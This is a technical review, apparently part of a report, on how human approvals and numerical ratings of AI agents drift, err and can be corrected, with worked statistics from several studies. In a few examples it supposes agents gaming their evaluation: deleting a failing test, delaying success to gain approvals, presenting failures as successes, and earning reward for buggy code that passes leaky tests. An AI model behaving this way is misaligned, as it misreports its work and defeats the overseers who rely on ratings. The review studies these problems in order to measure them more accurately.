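Raters may need written criteria for each rating as well as a written goal. The dog trainers had a written goal, to reach the yellow square quickly without touching green, but their ratings still depended on what the dog had done before. Their slider was labeled only with rewards and punishments, so each person had to decide what deserved a treat. A question such as "Was this step on a shortest route that avoids green?" has the same answer whatever the dog did before. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports Garg and Johari's finding that defining each level of a rating scale can counter drift.

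A written standard probably helps, most of all where the rater can check the answer. It helps less with words like "adequate" or "helpful", which raters must still interpret from experience. It also has a drawback in training. Praise for a half-right action gives a struggling agent a direction to improve in, but a rater applying a strict standard would mark both that action and a disastrous one wrong.

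Another answer is to build an algorithm that works whichever meaning the trainer has in mind. Shah and colleagues proved that E-COACH, their modified version of COACH, converges under reward, verdict and advantage feedback alike. The modification accounts for discounting, which counts a reward t steps away as γᵗ of its full value, where γ is a number below 1. In one of their examples, going left brings a reward of 4 at once and 10 a step later, while going right brings 10 at once, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. The original COACH ignores γ and always goes left. E-COACH corrects this by multiplying each update by γᵗ.

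The proofs assume that the trainer sticks to one meaning and applies it without mistakes. They guarantee that learning converges, though possibly to a policy that is only better than similar policies. The proof for verdicts also sums approvals over a task that never ends. If the task ended on success, the agent might earn more approvals by delaying success. E-COACH did well under all three kinds of feedback in a simulated grid world, but no people took part in the test.

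Even a perfect algorithm of this kind would help only with training. It could reach a good policy without anyone knowing what the trainer meant, but a designer who wants to judge an agent's quality from its ratings needs to know what the raters meant by them.

### Expectations in ratings of language models

Chen and colleagues studied people who were judging rather than teaching. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote that one is better, that they are tied or that both are bad. The researchers analysed 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change during that time.

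The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Individual visitors gave this vote more often over time, and later newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Controlling for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts made little difference. But in 2024, when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start.

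These voters seem to have compared each model with what they had come to expect of AI in general. They couldn't have compared it with its own past performance, because they didn't know which model they were judging. Voters were also no harsher right after seeing a strong model, which suggests that their standard builds up slowly. The data do not show which other AI systems each person had used, or whether people demanded more or just noticed more flaws. The site also identifies visitors by network address, so what it counts as one visitor may sometimes be several people.

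Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, manipulated people's expectations of a language model. Each of 162 participants used one of six models to produce an image, a message to an employer and some funny acronyms. A web page first described the model either accurately, as a stronger model or as a weaker one. Before using it, participants told it was stronger rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those told it was weaker. The gap was smaller after the three tasks but remained, even though the description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work.

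High expectations therefore raised ratings in this study but lowered them in the dog experiment. The two studies asked different questions. The dog's trainers rated a single step, which could fall short of what they expected, while Morabito and colleagues asked for an overall impression, which the description had already shaped. People who had read the flattering description did show disappointment by lowering their opinion with use, while those who had read the unflattering one raised theirs. A designer cannot assume that a good reputation always biases ratings in the same direction.

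Morabito and colleagues also report that the quality of people's work did not predict how their opinion of the model changed, but their sense of whether it had met expectations did. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Another language model scored the work, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those of human raters, whose scores correlated no better with one another. The study could easily have missed a real relation between quality and change of opinion because its measure of quality was so noisy. The link with expectations is unsurprising, since people who say that a model exceeded their expectations will naturally tend to say that their opinion of it has risen.

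Both studies concern conversations with language models rather than agents carrying out long tasks. Neither repeats the dog experiment by showing raters the same action after different histories.

### Comparing two versions of an agent

If raters reported the advantage exactly, an agent's average rating would not depend on how good the agent is. V is the average of the action values under the agent's own policy, so once raters know what to expect, the advantages average to zero. In the late stage of the coding example, the agent patches 10% of the time, with an advantage of −3.6, and fixes the cause 90% of the time, with an advantage of +0.4, so its average is 0. The early agent, which nearly always deletes the test, also averages 0.

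Real raters probably subtract only part of what they expect. If they subtract a fraction k of V, the average rating is (1 − k) × V. If k is 0.8, a new version that is 2 points better will gain only 0.4 points once raters are used to it. Something similar happened across Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues calculate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6% between those months.

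If version 1 of an agent averaged 7 in January and version 2 averages 7 in June, the designer cannot conclude that nothing has improved. A better test is to have the June raters score old recordings of version 1 mixed with recordings of version 2, without telling them which is which. If version 1 now averages 5.5, then version 2 is 1.5 points better by June's standard, and the standard has become 1.5 points stricter since January.

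Chen and colleagues tested such a correction by estimating the monthly drift from other pairs of unchanged models and subtracting it from each model's results. This cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.4 points a month to 0.2. *Who Drifted* (2026) applies the same principle to language models that act as judges, by having each one score a fixed set of items repeatedly. Human raters may remember a recording, so a designer would need enough old recordings to avoid showing anyone the same one twice.

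Testing both versions at the same time also avoids the problem, provided users don't know which one they have. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) reports such comparisons for coding agents. Users were 5.86% more satisfied with an agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet than with one running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a separate test, users were 7.83% more satisfied with the Claude 4 Sonnet agent than with one running on GPT-5. We can subtract these figures to conclude that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would beat GPT-5 by about 2% only if users expected the same of a coding agent in both tests.

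## Binary approvals and their error rates

Even a rater who applies one standard consistently and means each approval as a verdict will sometimes press the wrong button. What a designer can learn from the approvals depends on how often raters err and whether their errors are mostly approvals of bad behaviour or rejections of good behaviour.

### Equal errors in both directions

Suppose first that the label accuracy, C, which is the probability that a label is correct, is the same for good and bad actions. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) uses this assumption in a learning algorithm called Advise. A trainer watches an agent and labels some of its actions "right" or "wrong". The trainer is assumed to know the right action, so an error occurs only when the agent receives a different label from the one the trainer intended.

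If an action really is right, each "right" label had probability C and each "wrong" label had probability 1 − C. If the action is wrong, these probabilities swap. One "right" and one "wrong" label therefore cancel out, and all that matters is the lead D, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was as likely as not to be right before anyone labelled it, Bayes' rule gives:

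probability that the action is right = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

If each label is correct with probability C = 0.8, each label in the majority's lead multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A lead of three labels makes the odds 64 to 1, or a 98% chance. At C = 0.55, each label multiplies the odds by only 1.22, and the same lead gives a 65% chance.

To be 95% sure which answer is right, a designer needs one answer to lead by 3 labels at C = 0.8 and by 15 at C = 0.55. If the designer stops as soon as either answer has the required lead, this takes about 5 labels on average at C = 0.8 and about 136 at C = 0.55, because nearly half the labels are then wrong. At C = 0.5, no number of labels is enough. Below 0.5, labels become useful again, since *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) found that a trainer who is always wrong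 helps as much as one who is always right, once the agent knows which it has.

The formula assumes that C is correct. At C = 0.8, 53 "right" labels and 50 "wrong" ones give the same 98% probability that the action is right as three "right" labels and no "wrong" ones. But a trainer who is right 80% of the time would almost never produce such an even split, so a designer who sees one should doubt the value of C rather than conclude that the action is almost certainly right.

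To choose between actions, Advise assumes that the trainer has a single best action in mind for each situation, so a "right" label for one action counts against the others. It gives each action a weight of (C/(1 − C))^D, where D is the action's lead. If C is 0.8 and the leads are +2 for going up, 0 for going right and −1 for going left, the weights are 16, 1 and 0.25, which gives "up" a probability of 93%. The agent then multiplies these probabilities by those it has learned from its own experience of the task. When C is close to 0.5, the weights are nearly equal and the choice depends mainly on that experience.

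### Tests with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two video games. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two pellets on a 5 × 5 grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a 4 × 4 grid without hitting a car or falling into water. A program acted as the trainer, using a list of the best actions that a person had drawn up. The team could therefore set both how accurate the labels were and how often the agent received one.

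Advise was compared with three methods that convert labels into rewards. The best of the three was Action Biasing, which gives an action a bonus or penalty, based on its past labels, when the agent chooses what to do.

The paper's results table appears to swap the settings of two conditions. It lists "reduced consistency" with perfect accuracy and labels on only 10% of actions, and "reduced frequency" with 55% accuracy and labels on every action. The text and graphs have these settings the other way round, and the figures below follow the text. They show the gain over an agent that learned without a trainer, as a share of the maximum possible score.

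| Actions labelled | Label accuracy | Pac-Man: Advise | Pac-Man: Action Biasing | Frogger: Advise | Frogger: Action Biasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 55% | −0.01 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Perfect labels on a tenth of the actions helped much more than 55% accurate labels on all of them, as we would expect from information theory. A perfect yes-or-no label carries up to one bit of information, and a 55% accurate one carries less than a hundredth of a bit, so having ten times as many doesn't make up the difference. The 55% accurate labels didn't harm Advise's performance, but Action Biasing gave them too much weight and did worse at Pac-Man than an agent with no trainer.

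The comparison somewhat favors Advise, which was given the true value of C, while the other methods kept the settings that had worked best with a perfect trainer. When Griffith and colleagues varied the size of the bonus in Action Biasing, a large bonus worked well with 80% accurate labels, but no bonus worked best with 55% accurate ones. Much of Advise's advantage therefore seems to come from being set to the trainer's actual reliability.

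They also gave Advise wrong values of C when the true value was 0.8. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent learned barely faster than it would have without feedback. With an estimate of 1.0, it learned faster than with the correct value, at least in these games. An estimate of 1.0 is risky in general, because it treats a one-label majority as proof, and when labels are rare, a wrong one may never be corrected.

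*Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2021) adapted the method to neural networks and tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. With perfect labels, the agent did 16% better over the course of learning than one without a trainer. With 75% accurate labels the gain was 4%, which could be due to chance, and with 60% accurate labels there was no gain. Here too the algorithm was given the true accuracy of the labels.

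### Human teachers and repeated errors

A program that errs at random is a convenient but unusual trainer. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) lists seven traits of human advice that a simulated trainer might copy, including delay, changing intentions and a preference for praise. The program in Griffith's tests had two of these traits, limited accuracy and limited availability.

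One reviewer of *Policy Shaping*, a paper published at the machine-learning conference NIPS, worried that people may be "systematically inconsistent". For example, someone teaching a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for going near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. An expert trainer deliberately stops rewarding behaviour that earned praise before. Griffith and colleagues replied that the labels only guide the agent's exploration, and that the agent will eventually learn the right behaviour from the game's score. This answer works only if the agent has a score to learn from as well as the approvals.

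Errors can also repeat without any such plan. Suppose a trainer misunderstands one situation in five and gives the same wrong label every time it comes up. Each label still has an 80% chance of being correct, but the second and third labels for an action add no new information. After three "right" labels, the formula gives a 98% chance that the action was right, when the true chance is still 80%.

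Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in a footnote to *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that someone who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. They tried Advise with 26 volunteers, who watched recordings of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They set C to 0.7 without measuring it, then trained agents on the labels and averaged the agents' scores over 1,000 games.

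| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers | 462 | 413 |

The volunteers did better than the simulated teacher because they accepted several good strategies. The simulated teacher accepted only one and marked any other action as bad, even if it also led to a win. Measuring the volunteers' accuracy against the simulated teacher's answers would have counted some of their best labels as errors.

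The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people's labels can help this kind of agent, but it doesn't settle the reviewer's objection. The recordings showed an agent that wasn't learning, so people had no reason to raise their standards over time. Pac-Man also paused after each move to give people time to respond, which removed most of the problem of delay.

Contrary to what the survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests, agents learned better when they took silence as approval, even if the volunteers had been told that it would count as disapproval. Part of the reason is that the recorded play was better than random. Labelling every recorded action "good" worked better than labelling every one "bad", so an agent that took silence as approval was usually right, whatever the volunteer had meant.

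Labels given live can be much less accurate. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a trial using *Mountain Car*, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Ten students judged the car's last action with a yes or no, and ten others recommended its next action. Each had half a second to respond. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which reuses the results, reports that 48% of the judgements and 95% of the recommendations were correct.

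The students had all been told how to solve the problem, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the errors. The 2020 paper suggests that delay may be the cause. The best action usually stays the same from one moment to the next, so a late "go left" is still good advice, but a late "yes" may be applied to an action the student didn't mean to approve. The samples are small, and judging also requires noticing what the car has just done, which recommending does not. Still, a designer who assumed 80% accuracy would have been badly wrong.

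### Unequal errors

A user who approves nearly everything rarely errs on good actions and often errs on bad ones, so a single accuracy figure describes that user poorly. We need two. Sensitivity, s, is the share of good behaviour that raters approve, and specificity, t, is the share of bad behaviour that they reject. If an agent acts well a share q of the time, its approvals consist of the good behaviour that raters recognise and the bad behaviour that they let through:

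approval rate = qs + (1 − q)(1 − t)

Solving for q gives:

q = (approval rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. Much of the recent work on the correction concerns language models that judge other models, but the same algebra applies to human judges.

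Suppose raters approve 95% of good behaviour and 80% of bad behaviour. An agent that acts well 90% of the time gets an approval rate of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 93.5%. One that acts well 70% of the time gets 90.5%, and one that never acts well gets 80%. The 20-point difference in how often the first two agents act well produces only a 3-point difference in approval.

The label accuracy of these raters depends on which agent they judge. They label 87.5% of the better agent's actions correctly and 72.5% of the worse agent's, although they behave exactly the same way towards both. A designer who measures C on a good agent and then applies it to a poor one will trust the labels too much.

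The agent at the beginning of the report had 85% approval. If its raters are the lenient ones just described, it acts well only 33% of the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a stricter judge as its example, one that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. With that judge, 85% approval means that 92% of the agent's behaviour is good. The stricter judge's approval rate overstates how often an agent acts well if the true figure is below 75% and understates it if the true figure is above 75%. At exactly 75%, the judge's errors cancel out.

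### When approvals say almost nothing

Approval rises by s + t − 1 points for each one-point rise in quality. This quantity is called Youden's index, or J, and is 0.15 for the lenient raters. As s + t approaches 1, J approaches zero, and raters approve good and bad behaviour at nearly the same rate. If they approve 80% of each, every agent gets an 80% approval rate, and the correction would require dividing by zero.

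Correcting for rater error gives imprecise estimates when raters approve good and bad work at similar rates. Suppose lenient raters approve 95% of good work and 80% of bad work, a difference (J) of 0.15. If they approve 92% of 1,000 independent judgements, the corrected estimate of the share of work that is good is (0.92 − 0.8)/0.15 = 80%. The approval rate has a sampling error of about 1.7 points either way, which becomes 11 points in the corrected estimate after dividing by 0.15. The variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J² (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*), so when J halves, a designer needs roughly four times as many judgements for the same precision.

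Those extra judgements don't help if the designer has the wrong values of s and t. An approval rate of 92% means a quality of 88% if the lenient raters really reject 30% of bad behaviour, but only 40% if they reject 10%. Designers usually estimate s and t from a sample of cases with known answers, though some methods don't need such a sample.

A specificity as low as 0.2 is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge raised no false alarms and caught a random fifth of all failures, a reported failure rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 10%.

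A reported failure rate of zero is harder to interpret. The paper rightly does not conclude that the true rate is also zero, although the same calculation gives that result. A judge that recognises one failure pattern in five can miss every failure of an agent that fails in the other four ways, and only independent evidence would reveal those failures.

Comparing agents is also difficult because raters may be better at spotting one agent's failures than another's. Suppose agent A acts well 80% of the time and agent B 70%, and raters approve 95% of the good behaviour of both. They reject half of A's failures but only 20% of B's, because B describes its failures as successes. A then gets 86% approval and B gets 90.5%, which puts B ahead by 4.5 points even though A is better. If the designer corrects both figures with the specificity measured on B, the estimated quality is 40% for A and 70%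 for B, which widens B's false lead to 30 points.

Fiedler found a real case of this kind, in which two language models answered biology questions and a third judged the answers. The judge's J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. On these questions, a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model before sharing a correction between them, which uses up part of the labelling effort that sharing was meant to save.

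### Training on approvals with unequal errors

The same sum, s + t, determines whether training helps. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common method in which a language model makes several attempts at a task and training favours those that score above the group's average. A good attempt is approved with probability s and a bad one with probability 1 − t, so good attempts score higher on average exactly when s + t is greater than 1.

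In Rad and colleagues' model, bad attempts die out whenever s + t is above 1, and errors in the approvals only slow this down. If s + t equals 1, the AI learns nothing, and if it is below 1, bad attempts take over. They also trained a small language model to write Python programs, adding artificial errors to the verdicts. Its accuracy on new problems improved when s + t was above 1 and got worse when it was below.

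The code editor example from earlier in the report falls below this threshold. If 20% of programmers accept the correct edit and 40% accept the buggy one, s is 0.2 and t is 0.6, which add up to 0.8.

Even the lenient raters, with a sum of 1.15, would in theory train a good agent eventually, assuming they are equally likely to miss every kind of failure. But if they never notice one particular flaw, they approve every attempt that has it and only 95% of the correct ones. The sum for that flaw is 0.95, and training would favour the flaw over correct work. This would not show up in an average over all failures.

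Some evidence suggests that real errors cluster like this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on the verdicts of software tests that passed some faulty programs. As theory predicts for a checker that is right on balance, faulty programs did not take over. But in two of the three families of runs, their share of the rewards stayed flat when it should have declined. In one run whose overall results looked fine, nearly half of the wrongly given reward went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated in tasks that a designer could have identified in advance.

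### Error patterns in simulated robot raters

Researchers who need thousands of labels often write programs that imitate the mistakes of human raters. *B-Pref* (2021) introduced a widely used set of such mistakes for raters who compare two clips of behaviour. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapted them to good-or-bad labels on single clips of simulated walking and running robots. Each clip has a score between 0 and 1 for qualities such as stable posture and steady gait, weighted by what the simulated user cares about. An error-free user labels the clip good if its score is above 0.5.

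For each label, the program picks one of five kinds of imperfection at random. The settings below are for the milder of two noise levels.

- **Accidental flip:** the label is reversed 10% of the time.
- **Random threshold:** the chance of a "good" label rises smoothly with the score, and is 50% at a score of 0.5.
- **Near-threshold uncertainty:** a clip that scores within 0.1 of the threshold gets a label halfway between good and bad.
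- **Overweighting the end:** each step of the clip counts for 10% less than the step after it.
- **Skipping:** the label is missing 10% of the time.

The model behind Advise assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions and average out over many labels. Accidental flips fit this model, but errors near the threshold don't, because they depend on the behaviour being rated. Raters will make many more errors on an agent whose work is mostly borderline than on one whose work is plainly good or bad, so s and t will differ between the two agents even with the same raters.

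Overweighting the end of a clip biases the approval. At the milder setting, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight, compared with 20% under even weighting. A robot may therefore pass despite an early stumble if it finishes smoothly, or fail because of a late stumble after walking well.

Kim and colleagues report that the two noise levels altered 16% and 28% of the labels, and that their method for grouping users with similar tastes kept most of its advantage over the alternatives. At the milder setting of the random threshold, even a clip with a perfect score gets a "good" label only 62% of the time, which is close to guessing. This pattern accounts for roughly half or more of the altered labels, while accidental flips affect only 2% of all labels. The result is therefore mainly evidence that the method is robust to random error. No real people labelled the clips,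 and the team names real preferences as a next step.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Even an error-free binary label loses information. In Kim's set-up, clips that score 0.51 and 0.99 both count as good, so a robot that improved from one to the other would show no change in approval. Some disagreement among raters can help. If their thresholds differ, perhaps 55% will approve the first clip and nearly all will approve the second, so the share of approvals will reflect the difference between the clips.

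Binary approvals also leave out severity, which is a more serious loss. In the Pac-Man tests, the agent loses 1 point for wasting a move and 500 for running into the ghost, but the trainer can only label both "wrong". Suppose one coding agent fails on 10% of its tasks, always by leaving untidy code that takes a minute to fix. Another fails on 5%, always by deleting files that take 100 minutes to restore. The second has the higher approval rate, 95% against 90%, but its users spend 50 times as much time per task repairing its mistakes.

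Some researchers add a middle category. *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) lets raters label a clip of robot behaviour good, neutral or bad, where neutral means that the robot neither made progress nor ran a risk. With only two labels, a rater would have to group a robot that stands still with those doing the task or with those heading into danger.

A designer who wants to keep binary approvals fast could add a second yes-or-no question, such as "Did the agent do anything that you cannot undo?" The answers would distinguish an agent that wrote untidy code from one that deleted files, but only if raters noticed the deletion.

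## Numerical ratings, and how they compare with binary ones

On a scale from 0 to 10, a rater can give untidy code a 4 and a deleted folder a 0, but with binary labels they would have to mark both as bad. Most researchers who train agents on live human feedback have still collected binary approvals. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) attributes this partly to a belief that numerical ratings are noisy and unstable.

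### What a number adds and what it assumes

Ratings rank an agent's work and indicate how far apart two pieces are, while approvals only divide it into two groups. How much more useful ratings are depends on where the approval threshold lies. Suppose a rater's impressions of an agent's work follow a bell curve centered on the agent's average quality, and the rater either reports each impression as a number or approves whatever passes a fixed threshold. If half the work passes, detecting a small difference between two agents takes about 1.6 times as many approve-or-reject verdicts as ratings. If 95% passes, it takes about 4.5 times as many, because a slightly better agent would change very few of the verdicts.

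That calculation, like any average of ratings, treats the steps between ratings as equal, so going from 2 to 5 counts as the same improvement as going from 5 to 8. But Yu and colleagues point out that a person may see the distance from 5 to 7 as different from the distance from 3 to 5.

Suppose agent A gets two 5s, and agent B gets a 2 and a 7. A has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if the rater gives a 7 only to work that would deserve a 9 on an evenly spaced scale, B's average should be 5.5, which puts B ahead. The share of work rated 6 or higher doesn't depend on how the ratings are spaced, which is a reason to report it next to the average.

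An average over several people also assumes that they all use the scale in the same way.

### When raters use different scales

Suppose agent A's true quality is 7 and agent B's is 6. A lenient rater, who scores everything 1.5 points too high, happens to judge mostly B. A strict rater, who scores everything 1.5 points too low, judges mostly A.

| | Runs of A | Score for A | Runs of B | Score for B | Rater's own mean |
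|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 10 | 8.5 | 40 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Strict rater | 40 | 5.5 | 10 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Average over all runs | | 6.1 | | 6.9 | |

Both raters put A one point ahead, yet the overall average puts B ahead by 0.8.

A common fix is to centre the scores by subtracting each rater's mean from that rater's scores. A then averages +0.32 and B −0.32, so the order is right, but the gap is 0.64 when it should be 1. The gap shrinks because each rater's mean reflects both the rater's severity and the agents they saw, and centring removes both. If the lenient rater had judged only B and the strict rater only A, both agents would have averaged zero after centring. Centring also removes the overall level, so if both agents improved by two points, the centred scores would not change.

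A designer can do better by estimating the raters' offsets and the agents' quality together, as Zhang and Esposito did for their interview agent. In this example, this joint estimate recovers the full one-point gap because each rater has judged both agents. Giving every rater the same mix of agents is simpler. With 25 runs of each agent per rater, the plain averages would be 7 and 6.

People also differ in how much of the scale they use. Standardising corrects for this by dividing the centred scores by the rater's standard deviation, so that someone who stays between 4 and 6 counts as much as someone who ranges from 0 to 10. But it exaggerates small differences when a rater has seen only similar work. If a rater gives four runs a 7 and one run an 8, the 8 becomes +2, as if that run had been outstanding.

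Standardising raters' scores has had mixed results. When Graham, Baldwin and colleagues collected ratings of machine translations on a continuous scale, quality control and standardising together raised kappa, a measure of agreement between raters beyond chance, by up to 0.144. But John Langford, programme chair of a machine-learning conference in 2012, tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

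Written definitions don't guarantee a shared scale either. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021) describes a student paper competition whose judges had a definition for every score. One judge gave a paper's modelling an 8, meaning it was comparable to an average published paper in the field's journals, while another gave it a 4, meaning it needed a major revision. This single case was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such gaps occur. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* adds that small features of the rating interface can influence how annotators behave.

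Langford's remark comes from *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018), which explains why simple corrections can fail. One reviewer's 0.2 may mean the same as another's 0.1, while the first reviewer's 0.3 means the same as the other's 0.9. No uniform offset or stretch can line up their scores.

Many researchers conclude that only the order of each person's scores is worth keeping. Wang and Shah proved that this discards information even in a very unfavourable case. Two raters each score one agent, assigned at random, using any scale that gives better work a higher score. Neither rater has judged both agents, so a designer who kept only rankings would have to guess at random which agent is better. Picking the agent with the higher score may be no better than guessing. With the lenient and strict raters above, the lenient rater's agent always scores higher, and that agent is A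 only half the time.

Wang and Shah's rule picks the higher-scoring agent with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores:

probability = (1 + w)/2, where w can be, for example, gap/(1 + gap)

If the lenient rater gets A, A scores 8.5 and B scores 4.5, a lead of +4 for A, and the rule picks A with a probability of 90%. If the lenient rater gets B, A scores 5.5 and B scores 7.5, a lead of −2, and the rule still picks A with a probability of 17%. Averaged over both assignments, the rule is right 53% of the time. The two leads always add up to a positive number, because their sum equals the lenient rater's preference for A plus the strict rater's. The rule therefore beats a coin toss whatever scales the raters use.

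An advantage of three percentage points is too small to be much use. But the guarantee depends on assigning raters at random, which takes little effort and also makes ordinary averages more trustworthy.

### The same clips, judged twice

One person's ratings can also vary from one occasion to the next. Yu and colleagues measured this by having 90 workers on Mechanical Turk watch three-second clips of a humanoid robot trying to reach and press a green button. Each clip showed one movement, and the clips came in order from six attempts, three of which succeeded. Forty-five workers marked each clip good or bad, and the other 45 rated it from 0 to 10.

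Workers labelled 100 clips and then, without being told, the same 100 again in the same order. In a pilot, three robotics experts had failed to notice the repetition. The comparison below also shows the agreement expected by chance if people used every label equally often and their second answer was independent of their first.

| | Agreement with own first answer | Chance, if labels are used evenly |
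|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that numerical ratings are less consistent than approvals, but that the difference disappears if small mismatches of up to two points are allowed. That allowance is generous, because if someone first rated a clip 5, any second rating from 3 to 7 counts as agreement.

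If people use the scale evenly, numerical ratings compare better with binary ones after correcting for chance. Agreement within two points on the scale is then 37 percentage points above chance out of a possible 60, compared with 26 out of 50 for binary labels. But someone who uses only the values from 5 to 9 would agree within two points 76% of the time by chance, so 77.7% would be barely above chance. Binary labels have the same problem: someone who approves 80% of clips at random would match their own earlier label 68% of the time. Most workers gave a balanced mix of high and low values, but some gave mostly high ones, so the true chance levels are probably higher than the table suggests, and we can't tell from the averages alone which format is more consistent.

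Many workers also became more generous or harsher overall between sessions. Yu and colleagues counted a shift when a worker's average rating changed by more than 0.5 points on the numerical scale, or when their approval rate changed by more than five percentage points. They also tested whether each worker's two sets of answers differed significantly.

| Workers out of 45 | Binary | 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
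| Average rose | 23 | 25 |
| Average fell | 10 | 16 |
| Little change | 12 | 4 |
| Statistically significant change | 15 | 27 |

A worker's approval rate can easily change by five percentage points by chance. If a worker changed 24 of 100 labels at random, with each change equally likely to go either way, the rate would rise or fall by more than five points about three times in ten. The significance test requires a much larger change, roughly 20 percentage points for someone who approves about half the clips. A third of the binary raters showed a significant change, even though they rated identical clips within a half-hour session.

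More of the workers who gave numbers changed significantly, but this doesn't show that asking for numbers makes people drift more, because a finer scale also makes a change easier to detect. In both groups, more people grew generous than grew harsh, whereas Ji and Chen inferred that people training game agents came to expect more over time. These workers may have differed because they were watching recordings and had no stake in whether the robot improved.

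Raters also differed greatly from one another. A typical binary rater's answers differed significantly from those of 58% of the others in the group, and a typical numerical rater's from those of 84%, although differences are again easier to detect with numbers. The test compares only how often people used each label, so two people who each approved 60% of the clips would count as alike even if they approved different clips.

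Yu and colleagues then measured how well the feedback correlated with three quantities that learning algorithms are designed to extract from it: the value of an action, its rank among the available actions, and its advantage. The correlations did not differ significantly between the formats (p = 0.97, 0.75 and 0.81). With 45 people in each group, however, such a test would miss a difference of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time, so the result doesn't prove that the formats are equally good.

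The correlations also compare only the order of values, so they don't measure strength, which is one of the two things a number is supposed to add. Even a rater who approved exactly the better half of the clips would reach a correlation of only about 0.87 with a finely graded target, because all the approved clips tie. If numerical ratings did no better than binary labels despite this limit, error may have obscured much of their extra detail.

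Numerical ratings did not take noticeably longer to give than approvals. Sessions averaged 29 minutes and 56 seconds with numerical ratings and 29 minutes and 22 seconds with approvals.

### STEADY: sorting one person's numbers into two groups

A 6 can be praise from one person and criticism from another, so Yu and colleagues built a filter called STEADY that works out what each person's ratings mean. It then passes the results to a learning algorithm designed for positive and negative feedback.

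1. It sorts the person's first 20 ratings into a positive group (those above their average) and a negative group (the rest).
2. It tries each new rating in both groups and keeps it where it leaves the groups further apart. The measure of distance is, roughly, how far the values in one group would have to move to match those in the other.
3. It gives the rating a weight. Ratings beyond their own group's mean, on the side away from the other group, count for more than 1 and up to about 2. Ratings between the two means count for less than 1.
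4. If the rating lies within three standard deviations of both groups' means, STEADY usually swaps the lowest positive rating and the highest negative one, which reduces the overlap.
5. It multiplies the label by the weight and passes on the result.

If someone gives mostly 6s and 9s, STEADY treats the 6s as criticism, although they are above the middle of the scale.

Yu and colleagues tested the filter by training a separate model on each worker's feedback with TAMER, the method that learns to predict a trainer's feedback. They ran each model ten times on the real robot and scored it with the task's own reward, which could range from −50 to 14. They compared STEADY with binary feedback and with three simpler ways of using the numerical ratings.

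| Feedback used for training | Average score below STEADY |
|---|---|
| Binary labels | 4.22 |
| Numbers, with anything above 5 counted as good | 4.99 |
| Numbers minus 5 | 5.12 |
| Numbers, with anything above the recent average counted as good | 6.07 |

All four differences are statistically significant. By subtraction, binary labels scored 0.8 to 1.9 points higher on average than each of the simpler ways of using numerical ratings, though gaps that small may be due to chance. On this evidence, numerical ratings are worth collecting for training if the designer processes them well, but may bring no benefit otherwise.

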